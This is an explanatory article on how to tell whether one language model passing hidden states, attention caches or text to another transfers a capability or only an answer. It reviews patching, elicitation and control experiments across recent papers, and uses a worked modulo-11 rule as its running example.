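# Telling capability transfer from answer transfer when one model passes information to another

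## Passing an answer and passing an ability

A language model can pass information to another language model, which may then correctly answer a question it gets wrong alone. Engineers build such systems because models differ in size, training and the documents they are given. The information can be ordinary text or the numbers the first model computes while producing text. When the second model answers correctly, it may have gained an ability that it can use on new questions, or it may have received the answer to this one question and repeated it. A small model that gains the ability could work without the large one, but if it only receives answers, the large model has to run again for every question.

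The model that produces the information is the *sender*, the model that uses it is the *receiver*, and whatever passes between them is the *message*. The same problem comes up inside a single model when researchers copy part of its internal state from one prompt to another and see how the output changes.

### Hidden states, caches and patching

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction to every list. The list for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*, or activation. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token's state take in information from the states of earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each token's state separately. After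 the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, an account of a browser tool for non-experts, point out that the model makes such a prediction at every token of its input. So the sender's hidden states can already contain its guess at the first token of its answer before it has written anything.

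In attention, the layer computes three further lists from each state: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the earlier values in those proportions. A token never reads from later tokens, so its keys and values don't change as the text grows, and programs store them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that this cache contains no information that the hidden states lack. The model computes each key and value from a hidden state by fixed arithmetic, rescaling the state, multiplying it by the model's weights and, for keys, applying a rotation that encodes the token's position. Six models of up to 4 billion parameters each generated the same 30 tokens with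 the cache as without it. A KV cache sent as a message is therefore a transformed copy of the sender's hidden states at every layer, including the late layers, which are likely to contain a prediction.

*Patching* means replacing an internal state in one run with a state from another run and letting the run continue. It takes three runs. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the source run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model predicts "Paris". The target run uses "The Colosseum is in", and the model predicts "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but with the hidden state at one layer and one token copied from the source run. If the output shifts to "Paris", researchers usually infer that the copied state was enough to cause the source behavior in the new setting.

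The amount copied affects what a swap can show. The hidden states of all the tokens at one layer determine everything the model computes after that layer, so replacing all of them has to reproduce the source run's output. Qasim and colleagues ran full swaps across tasks and found exact agreement at every layer. A full swap would succeed for any skill, fact or answer, so it cannot show which of these the state contains.

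In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) write the output of a model that receives a message from another model as y = R(ψ(c, M)). Here M is the message, c is the receiver's own context (its prompt and the question), ψ inserts the message, and R is the rest of the receiver's computation. An experiment replaces M and holds everything else fixed. The formula applies whether the message is text or a cache.

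### A rule modulo 11

Suppose the sender has learned the rule 3x + 2 modulo 11, which means multiplying x by 3, adding 2, and keeping the remainder after division by 11. The receiver hasn't learned the rule and computes x + 1 instead. For x = 4, the right answer is 3, since 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3. The receiver alone would answer 5. The sender then works on the question and passes a message to the receiver, which answers 3.

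This is consistent with the sender having passed either a rule or an answer. Asking more questions doesn't help tell the two apart if the sender writes a new message for each question. Over the inputs 0 to 10, the receiver could score 11 out of 11 by copying the answer from each message, and its results would match those of a model that had learned the rule.

A better test is to keep the message made for x = 4 and change the question to x = 7. If the message passed on the rule, the receiver outputs 1, because 3 × 7 + 2 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 1. If it passed on only the answer, the receiver outputs 3 again. If it had no effect, the receiver gives its own guess, 8. Changing the question to x = 5 would be less useful because the rule and the receiver's own guess both give 6, so a correct reply wouldn't show that the rule had passed. Experiments with a mismatched message, meaning a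 well-formed one made for a different question, do something similar on a larger scale.

*Answer transfer* means that the receiver succeeds because the message contains the output for this question, or enough of it to read the output off. *Capability transfer* means that the message enables the receiver to compute right outputs for questions the sender did not answer in it. The definition excludes questions answered in the message because a message could list the answers for all eleven inputs (2, 5, 8, 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10). The receiver would then say 1 at x = 7 after receiving only answers. A receiver that can only look up entries in the list cannot answer at x = 12, where the rule gives 5.

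*The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of a capability. A model's measured performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, must stay well above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. One correct reply at x = 4 is far from enough to meet this definition.

### What the message might hold

The answer and the rule are only two of the things that could have passed. Here are the main possibilities, with the reply to expect under each when the message for x = 4 stays in place and the question changes to x = 7.

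| What the message holds | What the receiver must do itself | Reply at x = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer, 3 | Copy it | 3 |
| An intermediate result, 12 | Add 2 and reduce modulo 11 | 3 |
| The numbers 3 and 2 | Multiply, add and reduce | 1 |
| The numbers, with a method for multiplying and reducing | Follow the method | 1 |
| Nothing it can use | Guess x + 1 | 8 |

The second row shows a limit of the test. If the message contains 12, which is 3 × 4, and the receiver does the remaining steps, it outputs 3 for x = 7, just as it would if it had copied the final answer. Changing the remaining steps separates the two cases. If x stays at 4 but the question asks for 3x + 5, a receiver that got 12 computes 17 and outputs 6, while a receiver that got the final answer still outputs 3. This assumes that the question itself states the number to add. By the definition above, passing 12 is closer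 to answer transfer than to capability transfer, because the message already contains most of the work for this input.

This ambiguity also arises in real models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave large open models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with a row of meaningless dots between the question and the answer. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied only the cache entries at the dots from the run on one question (the source) into the run on the other (the target). With 100 dots, the source run's answer rose from around 96th to around 11th place in the target run's ranking of possible outputs, and the target run printed it in 13% of pairs. Because both questions add the same number, copying the fact and copying the sum would favor the same answer, so this result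 alone doesn't show which was copied. Questions that add two facts provide better evidence that the fact was copied rather than the sum. Copying only the positions where one of the two facts was readable recovered most of the effect, and the other positions contributed almost nothing.

A message can also be useful without containing any part of the answer. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, connected two copies of Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked text over several rounds. One copy was told which of ten slots the question asked about, and the other was given the table of codes for the slots. The first copy then had to give the code for that slot. It succeeded in 100% of cases when messages went out and back, in 9.8% with no message, and in 10.8% with a single late message. The outgoing message cannot have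 contained the code, since its sender did not have the table, but the reply must have contained the code or something equivalent. The successful exchange therefore passed both an input and an answer, which cannot be determined from the final accuracy alone.

*The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which two language models exchange hidden states while both are writing. The first model had the text of a problem about a recurrence, a rule that computes each term of a sequence from earlier terms. The second never saw the text, yet it recovered four starting values, three positions in the sequence and the form of the recurrence, wrote correct Python code and got 898. The result then passed back to the first model. This case corresponds to the "3 and 2" row of the table, but in a working system and with seven numbers instead of two. The second model could use this information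 only because it could already write Python.

### Elicitation

The same holds for 3 and 2. They convey the rule only to a receiver that can multiply, add and reduce modulo 11, and that takes 3 as the multiplier and 2 as the number to add. At x = 7, a receiver that swapped the two numbers would output 6, and one that could multiply and add but not reduce would output 23.

For a capable receiver, the message picks one rule out of many. There are 121 rules ax + b modulo 11, and naming one takes a little under 7 bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe the same effect in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A single example can settle which of many rules applies, if the right one is among the learner's candidates. They call this hypothesis collapse. A message can therefore convey a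 rule through answers alone. Learning that x = 4 gives 3 leaves eleven of the 121 rules possible, and learning that x = 0 gives 2 as well leaves only 3x + 2. A receiver able to solve for a and b could then answer x = 7 correctly from a message containing only those two answers, which would be capability transfer by the definition above.

In *elicitation*, the message triggers an ability the receiver already had. In the purest case, the receiver learned 3x + 2 modulo 11 in training but uses x + 1 by default, and the message only makes it switch to the stored rule. It then outputs 1 at x = 7, as it would if it had just received the rule. The changed question therefore distinguishes a passed answer from the other two explanations, but not a passed ability from elicitation. Donoway and colleagues make the general point that a model with a dormant ability and a model without it can start with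 the same accuracy, and both can improve after training.

Whether passing "3 and 2" counts as passing an answer or an ability depends on which ability is meant. The receiver gained something for this particular rule, because it had no way of knowing which of the 121 was meant, but it gained nothing in arithmetic modulo 11. One can check this by removing the message and spelling out another rule in the question, such as 5x + 4 modulo 11 at x = 7. If the receiver answers 6, it could already multiply and reduce. To pass those skills as well, the message would have to include a method, such as starting at 2 and counting up by 3 a total of x times, with 0 following 10. Even that requires a receiver that can count. Every message probably assumes some skill in its reader, so a claim of capability transfer always depends on prior skills, whether or not anyone has listed them.

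Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states of Qwen1.5-14B with and without step-by-step reasoning, mapped it into the smaller Qwen1.5-7B, and added it to that model's hidden states as it worked. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any instruction to reason in steps. They call this capability transfer. But they also found that success depends on what the receiver learned in its first round of training, and that the vector sharpens its outputs towards lines of reasoning that tend to succeed. They distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or a vector can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. In the terms used here, then, the result is elicitation. The 12-point gain is large and useful, but it gives no reason to expect the same vector to help a model that lacks the mathematics.

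### Other reasons for a gain

The content of a message often explains only part of the improvement, or none of it, though the discussion so far assumes that it is the cause. Zhang and Emu list extra computation, reuse of context and redundant reasoning as other sources of improvement, and Gazzaev and colleagues add a generic activation and cues about what kind of question to expect.

Extra computation is the easiest to overlook. A message usually adds tokens or cache entries to the receiver's input, and the receiver can compute at each one. In the experiments of Brauer and colleagues, adding dots that carry no information raised DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. The type and position of the filler matter when designing a control. On addition questions, scrambled counting or alphabet sequences helped less than orderly ones, and dots placed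 before the question did not help at all. In the modulo example, suppose the receiver's prompt already contains a few worked cases of the rule. With more room to compute, the receiver might find 3x + 2 on its own and answer 1 at x = 7. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the message conveyed the rule, when it only added padding.

A generic disturbance can also help the receiver by disrupting a bad habit. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) added vectors to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that were meant to shift its processing from English towards the language of a mathematics question. Average accuracy over 12 languages rose from 61.01% to 65.87%, while random vectors of the same size raised it to 62.43%. The 1.42-point gain from random vectors may well be chance, but without that comparison the full 4.86 points would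 have been attributed to the language shift. For Japanese, no setting of the method helped in trial runs, so the model was left unchanged and scored 55.95%, compared with 60.32% with random vectors.

When engineers train a module to connect two models, the training itself can produce the gain by adapting the receiver to the task, regardless of the message's content. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined five combinations of existing method and dataset in which communication added up to 15.44 points. Using a message from an unrelated question lowered accuracy by at most 0.60 points in all five. Content mattered more in Zhang and Emu's experiment, which measured a 15-point gain for Qwen3-4B on 60 competition problems. When the message came from a different problem, 8.33 of those points remained.

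The receiver may also succeed because of what it already knows. In the modulo example, it gets x = 5 right with no help, and a test set with many such inputs would make any message look good. Comparing the receiver with and without the message removes most of this effect, but not all, because the receiver may know enough to finish a question from a slight hint. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave receivers growing portions of another model's written reasoning and made them answer at once. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of the first correct replies came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, 64.4% came before that point, and the receivers already differed in accuracy before reading any of the reasoning. The gains looked similar, but they came largely from copying on AIME and in good part from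 the receivers' own knowledge on MMLU-Pro.

The last rival explanation is the scoring. A program has to find the answer in a reply before it can mark it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same 1,319 replies from Qwen3-8B to grade-school problems scored 54.59%, 87.87% or 90.37% depending only on the rule for extracting the answer. A comparison could still hold if the rule were equally generous to every condition, but a message often changes the form of the reply as well as its content. A scorer that accepts anything containing a 3 will accept "13", and it will accept "either 5 or 3" from a receiver when the message has only made its replies longer. Something similar happened in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), where a component that selects among candidate answers had learned to prefer long ones listing several names. A stricter matching rule lowered the system's score from 48.9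 to 19.2 but moved the baselines by only a few points.

Strict scoring rules can also create false effects. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a model appeared to give 154 right answers out of 400 without a hint and none out of 400 with a misleading one, a difference of 38.5 points. Every rejected reply contained the right answer followed by the source marker that the prompt had asked for. With the markers deleted, all 800 replies were scored as right.

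### When a hidden state seems to hold a skill

Much of the interest in these experiments comes from interpretability, the attempt to find out how a network works. Researchers in this field often claim that some hidden state encodes a skill, such as addition, and they often cite patching as evidence.

The Eiffel Tower example shows how little a successful patch may reveal. Both prompts ask for the city of a landmark, so in the target run the model was already using its ability to look up a city before anything was copied. The patch could have moved the identity of the landmark, the country, or "Paris" itself. Lincroft and colleagues applied the unembedding step early, to the layer-20 state at the word "Tower", and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. This is suggestive, but as they note, the readout shows what is present in a state, not what the model goes on to use.

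Claims about operations have the same problem. Copying a hidden state from a run that computes 3x + 2 modulo 11 at x = 4 into a run that computes x + 1 at x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 3. The state could encode the rule, but a state that held only the number 3 would have the same effect. If it holds only the number, then the claim that it encodes the rule wrongly predicts an output of 1 at x = 7. The claim also places the computation at a layer where it has already finished. An engineer who deletes the state to remove the skill will remove one output and leave the skill intact.

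One safeguard is a *same-answer control*, which swaps states between two prompts that share an answer but need different computations. For example, 3x + 2 and x + 10 both give 3 modulo 11 at x = 4. If a state from an x + 10 run pushes the output towards 3 as strongly as a state from a 3x + 2 run does, the push is not evidence about 3x + 2.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a case where the ordinary evidence looked excellent. One attention head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer) mattered for arithmetic with clock times. Removing it together with four others did damage, information about the task could be read from its state, and restoring that state repaired most of the damage. Quirke then copied the state from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt, and the log-probability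 of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But a state from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it even more, by 1.338. The head carried broad context from the source prompt, not a portable instruction to add.

*Test, then Route* (2026) studied models following prompt rules of the form "if this condition holds, give one answer, otherwise the other". A direction in the models' hidden states appeared to switch between the two branches. It still worked when the language of the rule changed but failed when the pair of answer words changed, so it had been tracking the answer words rather than the branch. In the earlier layers, however, the output did follow whether the condition was true.

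## A hidden state carried from one model into another

Researchers can also patch between two models. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, used this to let models communicate. They pause the receiver partway through its prompt, alter one of its hidden states using one of the sender's, and let it finish. They report gains of up to 27% over models that exchange text, with less than a quarter of the compute. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, translated the sender's hidden state before patching it into the receiver. They used much smaller models, and the patch either changed nothing or severely degraded the receiver's output.

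The first paper has the better results and the second has the better controls, which makes them awkward to compare.

### How the insertion works

In Ramesh and Li's method, the sender processes its prompt up to layer k and the receiver processes its own up to layer j. Call the sender's state at its last token a, and the receiver's state at its last token b. A function f(a, b) combines the two, and the result takes the place of b. They tried three functions that need no training:

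- replace: f(a, b) = a
- sum: f(a, b) = a + b
- mean: f(a, b) = (a + b)/2

The receiver then runs its remaining layers and generates its reply as usual. It computes the first word directly from the altered state and can attend to that state when generating later words. This takes less compute than sending a text message because the sender makes only one partial pass over its prompt, while writing a message requires a full pass for every token.

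If the models have different widths, the operation changes only part of the receiver's state. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 numbers per state and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096. When the smaller model is the sender, "replace" overwrites the last 3,072 numbers in the receiver's state and leaves the first 1,024 unchanged.

Ramesh and Li chose the layers by scoring pairs of layers between 1 and 30 on two simple games, and settled on layer 26 for both models. The 3B model has 28 layers and the 8B model has 32, so the receiver has little computation left after the insertion, and the inserted state has to be close to usable already.

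### Games in which only the sender has the facts

In the first game, Countries, the sender's prompt is a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens." The receiver's prompt asks which country Alice is in. In the second, Tip Sheets, the sender has short notes on some companies, and the receiver must pick a company to invest in. The sender and receiver are copies of the same model. The comparisons are a receiver with no message, a receiver with the sender's written message, and a single model that has both prompts.

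| Accuracy (%) | Countries, 3B | Countries, 8B | Tip Sheets, 3B | Tip Sheets, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 2 | 38.6 | 54.3 |
| Text message | 69 | 77 | 74.3 | 85.7 |
| Sum | 34 | 71 | 50.0 | 85.7 |
| Mean | 36 | 70 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
| Replace | 78 | 83 | 90.0 | 95.7 |
| Both prompts in one model | 84 | 86 | 100 | 100 |

In Countries, the message must have carried something specific to each question. The receiver's prompt contains no clue to the country, so neither a generic disturbance nor the receiver's own knowledge could have raised it from 0 to 78 correct answers out of 100. The Tip Sheets result is less clear, because the receiver can guess from a short list, and a message that only made it name a company would raise its score a little.

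The evidence for an advantage over text is weaker. The published confidence intervals are less than a point wide, but a score like 83% on 100 questions has a sampling error of about seven points either way. Ramesh and Li also chose the layers using these same games, which inflates the scores.

None of this is capability transfer, because the receiver is a copy of the sender and can already do everything the sender can. It is unclear whether the state contained the landmark or the country. The sender never saw the question, so "Greece" was not its next word, but a state can include a landmark's country before anyone asks for it, as with "France" in the Eiffel Tower example. Keeping the same message but asking for Alice's city would help distinguish the two, because a receiver that had got only "Greece" would have to guess the city.

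The result may also be fragile. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) tested "replace" on their own versions of the games, as a baseline in *KVComm*, a paper whose own method sends attention caches. With two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.00 on Countries, where a single model with both prompts scored 0.62 and text scored 0.58. With two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 0.01. On Tip Sheets, the 8B score rose from 0.05 to 0.36, no better than a blind choice among three companies. They argue that overwriting the last state destroys information the receiver needs. Ramesh and Li had guessed that the loss doesn't matter, because the receiver keeps its states for the earlier tokens. The prompts and scoring differ (Shi and colleagues give partial credit for overlapping words), but those differences hardly explain a drop from 83% to zero. The choice of layer or some detail of the code might explain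 it.

### Benchmarks on which both models have the question

The 27% comes from a different kind of experiment, in which both models get the same question. The sender is usually Llama-3.2-3B and the receiver Llama-3.1-8B. The text baseline is a debate, in which each model answers and then revises after reading the other's answer. On a set of formal logic questions, debate scored 37% and insertion 47%. This is a relative gain of 27%, but the difference is only ten questions out of 100 and could be due to chance. On grade-school mathematics, debate scored 75% and insertion 64%. Over all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, debate averaged 60.7% and insertion 62.7%.

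But some of the gains over the receiver alone are too large to be noise. High-school psychology rose from 65% to 85%, and college biology from 50% to 78%.

Answer transfer is an obvious possibility, since the message comes from the token just before the sender's reply. Ramesh and Li say that a late enough state includes the model's next-token prediction and its confidence. Shi and colleagues removed or kept the state of one token at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the last token's state mattered most for the output in the later layers.

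But the scores don't fit simple copying. The sender alone scored 30% on psychology and 11% on biology, so a receiver that copied its answers should have got worse. Ramesh and Li also tried sending the state from the end of the sender's full written reasoning. If the receiver were relying on the sender's answer, this should have helped, but scores were lower on five of the seven benchmarks.

The sender's own scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing among four options earns about 25%, but the 3B model got 16% on logic, 11% on biology and 0% on law. Ignorance alone is very unlikely to make a model miss 100 four-option questions in a row, so it was probably giving its answers in a form that the scorer rejected. This weakens the argument against copying, since the sender may have been able to answer many more questions than its scores suggest. Another possible explanation is that the inserted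 state changed how the receiver replied. In the sample replies for psychology, logic and biology, the combined system starts with "Step 1", and neither model does so on its own. A few samples are weak evidence, but getting the receiver to work in steps, or to answer in a form the scorer accepts, would be elicitation, and many different vectors could do that.

In a further experiment, Ramesh and Li used two copies of the 8B model, let one write a reply, and inserted its final state into the other. Scores again rose from 65% to 85% in psychology, and they rose from 50% to 74% in biology, from 20% to 40% in law and from 53% to 79% in public relations. These gains are at least about as large as those from the 3B sender, so they don't depend on the sender knowing anything that the receiver doesn't.

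Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 20% on the mathematics problems and Llama-3.2-3B scored 58%, but inserting the Qwen state into the Llama model without translating it raised the score to 75%. This is even more surprising than the results within a model family, because there is no reason to expect the 500th number in a state to mean the same thing in two separately trained networks. Ramesh and Li suggest that replacing a single token's state is a small enough change that the receiver still works, or that large models converge on similar representations. It is also possible that the receiver can't use any information in the state, and that the disturbance itself improves its score.

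They could have checked this by inserting a random vector of the same length. They compared against the models alone and the text debate, but not against a random vector, a vector of zeros or a state from a different question. The last omission matters most because Zhang and Emu used that comparison to isolate the effect of content. The benchmark gains may be real, but the experiments don't show what caused them.

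### A good fit that did not help

Zhang and Xin ran most of these missing controls. The sender is Pythia-160M and the receiver is Pythia-410M, two small open models that split text into the same tokens. Both receive the full prompt, which consists of a passage and a question that takes several steps of reasoning. A linear map translates the sender's states at one layer into the receiver's space at the corresponding depth, about two thirds of the way up. Because the tokens match, the method can replace the receiver's states at every token in the prompt, not just the last.

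The map is good by the usual measures. Its outputs have an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own states, where 1 means the same direction. It explains about 88% of the variance in those states after outputs and states are scaled to equal length. Zhang and Xin then tested the map on 396 questions, counting a reply as right if it contained the answer as a whole word or phrase. When they ran a condition several times, the counts are rounded averages.

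| What the receiver used | Score | Right, out of 396 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own states (no injection) | 0.088 | 35 |
| Text from the sender in place of the passage | 0.083 | 33 |
| Its own states plus a faint translated state | 0.093 | 37 |
| A partial blend of own and translated states | 0.049 | 19 |
| Translated states only | 0.003 | 1 |
| Translated states, rescaled to normal length | 0.008 | 3 |
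| Its own states, reinserted | 0.088 | 35 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.000 | 0 |
| Zeros | 0.003 | 1 |
| Translated states from another question | 0.006 | 2 |

Zhang and Xin tested the code that swaps states by reinserting the receiver's own states, a control called *self-injection*. If the code were broken, performance would drop in this condition too. The results matched the untouched receiver's exactly, so the drops in the other conditions come from the states they inserted.

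Replacing the receiver's states with zeros gives a baseline score for deleting them. Replacing them with the translated states did no better. The translated states had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the receiver's own, so this replacement was close to deletion. Rescaling the translated states removed the difference in length but raised the score only from one right answer to three. Their direction must therefore also be wrong in some way that affects the answers.

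*Norm-matched random vectors* have the same length as the translated states but an arbitrary direction. If they had worked as well as the translated states, length alone would have been enough. Here they scored zero. This control is much more useful when the translated states produce a gain, as in Ramesh and Li's benchmarks, because it shows whether any disturbance of that size would have produced the same gain.

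The additive arm scored 0.42 points higher than no injection, but the interval, from −0.42 to 1.26, includes zero. Zhang and Xin added the translated state at a strength of 0.01, which changes the receiver's state by about one percent at most, so the score should stay close to the baseline.

### Matched and shuffled states

The last row of the table is for mismatched messages. Zhang and Xin paired each question with the translated states of another question whose prompt has the same number of tokens. They had no partner of equal length for 13 prompts, so they also ran a stricter version without those, which scored 0.005 on 383 questions.

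They conclude that the remaining signal in the translated states comes from the identity of the question, not from some generic property of the states. The results don't support this. If it were true, states from the right question (matched) should produce more right answers than states from the wrong question (shuffled). Matched states gave one right answer, or three after rescaling, and shuffled states gave about two, so the difference is roughly zero.

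The translated states may still contain information about the question. Every arm with full replacement scored at the floor, and this test can't detect such information when the receiver can barely produce an answer. A shuffled version of the partial blend would have been a better test. The unshuffled blend still gave 19 right answers, so there was room for the score to drop when the states came from the wrong question.

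The untouched receiver isn't far above the floor either. It gets only 35 of 396 questions right when given the full passage, so it lacks the ability to use the information. Even that count may be too high. Zhang and Xin examined 65 replies that an older, looser rule had accepted although they were not exact matches. In 31 the answer was only part of another word, and in 29 it appeared by accident. The other five were real answers in a longer sentence, and all five came from the text arm.

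The experiment also has no *positive control*, a case in which transfer is known to work. Text might have served as one, but it scored no higher than sending no message. With a receiver this weak, a message could contain a good intermediate result and still not change the score.

The score is also limited because the map is trained to reproduce the receiver's own state for the same prompt. A perfect map would therefore be equivalent to self-injection, and the score would be 35. Full replacement could match the baseline but had no obvious way to beat it, particularly with a sender less than half the receiver's size.

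Ramesh and Li trained their optional map in the same way, on 3,072 sentences of web text. It raised the law score from 30% to 45% and lowered the psychology score from 85% to 70%. A map trained on mathematics problems instead raised the mathematics score from 66% to 78%. Ramesh and Li attribute this gain to a better fit, but a map that fit perfectly would only give the receiver's own score of 60%. The extra points must therefore come from something else, possibly the errors the map still makes.

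### Aligned states and usable states

Zhang and Xin show that two models' states can match closely without one being a working substitute for the other. When a vector with a cosine of 0.97 to the correct state is scaled to the receiver's normal length, the part perpendicular to the correct state is nearly a quarter of that length. If the later layers depend on small differences between states, an error of that size can obscure them.

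Unrelated states can also have a high cosine. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the states of words in several models and found similarities of almost exactly 1 for practically any pair, including random ones, because the state at the first token was so large that it dominated every average. Zhang and Xin report no cosine for mismatched questions, so it is hard to tell how much of their 0.97 is specific to a question.

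Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate the sender's state for a question. As a stricter measure of fit, he checked whether the translated state was closer to the receiver's state for the same question than to its states for 19 other questions. It was in 45 to 50% of cases for three pairs of models, where chance is 5%. To test whether the translated states were usable, he then inserted them into a receiver whose prompt was only "Answer:" and checked whether the generated text resembled the right question more than the other 19.

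This worked for one of the three model pairs. From Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, 23.3% of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when the state came from a wrong question. With Mistral-7B as the receiver, no trial succeeded, although the translated states had fitted just as well. The positive result is weak evidence because the 30 trials were ten questions run three times each, so the seven successes could come from only three questions. The transferred state also conveyed mostly the topic. Given the state for "What is the square of 9?", the receiver wrote about the area of a triangle, and given the state for a question about the wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. This is neither answer transfer nor capability transfer, although the comparison with the wrong question's state shows that the content had an effect.

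Translation between models can still work in some cases. Balasubramanian and colleagues mapped a reasoning direction from one Qwen model to a smaller one, which raised the smaller model's accuracy. Other systems train the receiving end to use the incoming states. For example, *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) uses an adapter to process them.

Gazzaev and colleagues trained such an adapter and ran the controls. In one task, they split a chain of two to four lookup facts between two copies of a small diffusion model. The receiver scored 8.6% with no message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from another example. Its score stayed near chance when it was given zeros, random vectors or its own message. When they changed a fact on the sender's side, the receiver gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9% of cases. This is hard to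 explain unless the fact, or the answer it leads to, passed through the channel.

Gazzaev and colleagues also used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, and gave each of two Dream-7B models one of the two facts needed. Accuracy was 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the right message and 46.8% with a message from another question. The 34-point gap between the right and wrong messages shows that the receiver used the content, but that content may well have been the answer. The part that writes the message had been trained to preserve the correct option, and the wrong messages came from questions with a different answer where possible. A receiver that partly copied the option would therefore show the same gap. The two explanations could be tested by sending a message from another question with the same correct option. If accuracy stayed near 80.8%, the receiver was copying the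 option, and if accuracy fell, the receiver was using something about the science.

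## Attention caches relayed between agents

A KV cache is much larger than a single hidden state because it covers every token the sender has read, at every layer. The receiver can attend to it as it would to its own earlier text. The developers of several systems report good results from relaying caches and attribute them to the information in the caches. In July and August 2026, two groups tested that explanation by giving receivers caches made for a different question.

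### Three ways to send a cache

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, made copies of one model work as a team. In the sequential version of their system, LatentMAS, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver take turns, each with its own instructions. Only the solver writes text, while the others produce *latent thoughts*. To produce these, the model feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token, and repeats this for m steps. Because the first layer normally receives a different kind of vector, the system first converts each state with a fixed matrix computed from the model's input and output weights. Accuracy was best at around 40 to 80 steps.

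An agent that has read t tokens and produced m latent thoughts has t + m entries in its cache at each layer. The next agent puts all of these entries in front of its own cache. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the sequential team scored 14.6% higher than a single model and 2.8% higher than the same team exchanging text. It also ran about four times faster than the text version.

Zou and colleagues support their explanation with two theorems. The first gives a lower bound on the amount of text needed to express m latent thoughts without loss, and this bound grows with the length of a hidden state. The second shows that an agent produces the same output from the relayed cache as it would if the previous agent's outputs were fed in directly. Both theorems would still hold if the receiver ignored the latent thoughts, because they concern how much a message can hold and whether it arrives intact.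 The cache also contains the t entries for the sender's prompt, so a receiver that uses the cache may be using only those.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models that have both read the question. Their caches differ in shape and in what the numbers mean, so a trained network called a fuser translates between them. At the layers a gate selects, the fuser replaces the receiver's cache C with C + F(C, S), where S is the sender's cache and F is the trained part. Both models stay frozen while the fuser learns from 500,000 general question-and-answer examples. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose from 36.95% to 47.95%, compared with 42.60% when the same models exchanged text messages.

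Shi and colleagues' method, KVComm, needs no training and sends the attention cache from only some layers. It ranks layers by how much attention they receive in a calibration run, combined with a bell-shaped weighting that favors certain depths. One calibration example is enough. They report accuracy close to, and sometimes above, that of a single model given all the text, while sending up to three times less data.

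### Signaling and listening

Researchers who train small agents to invent their own signals ran into this problem years earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements for communication. An agent shows *positive signaling* if its messages depend statistically on what it has observed or is about to do. It shows *positive listening* if some message makes it act differently than a message of zeros would. Agents can learn to signal without learning to listen, and *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver could ignore even informative messages.

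Zou and colleagues' theorems are relevant at most to signaling. Listening, which requires only that a message change the receiver's behavior, is easier to test. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak requirement, and it is very weak for a KV cache, because a cache full of noise meets it by ruining the receiver's output. Showing that the receiver uses a message's contents requires comparing its behavior on two well-formed messages with different contents.

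### The pairing effect

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, made this comparison on the released version of LatentMAS. They divided the questions into batches of 20 and shifted the caches within each batch, so that every question received the cache of another. The receiver saw exactly the same set of caches as before, and only the match between cache and question changed. They define the *pairing effect* as

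τ = (accuracy with the right cache) − (accuracy with a mismatched cache).

They also tried caches of zeros and of random numbers, the controls that Zhang and Xin used for hidden states.

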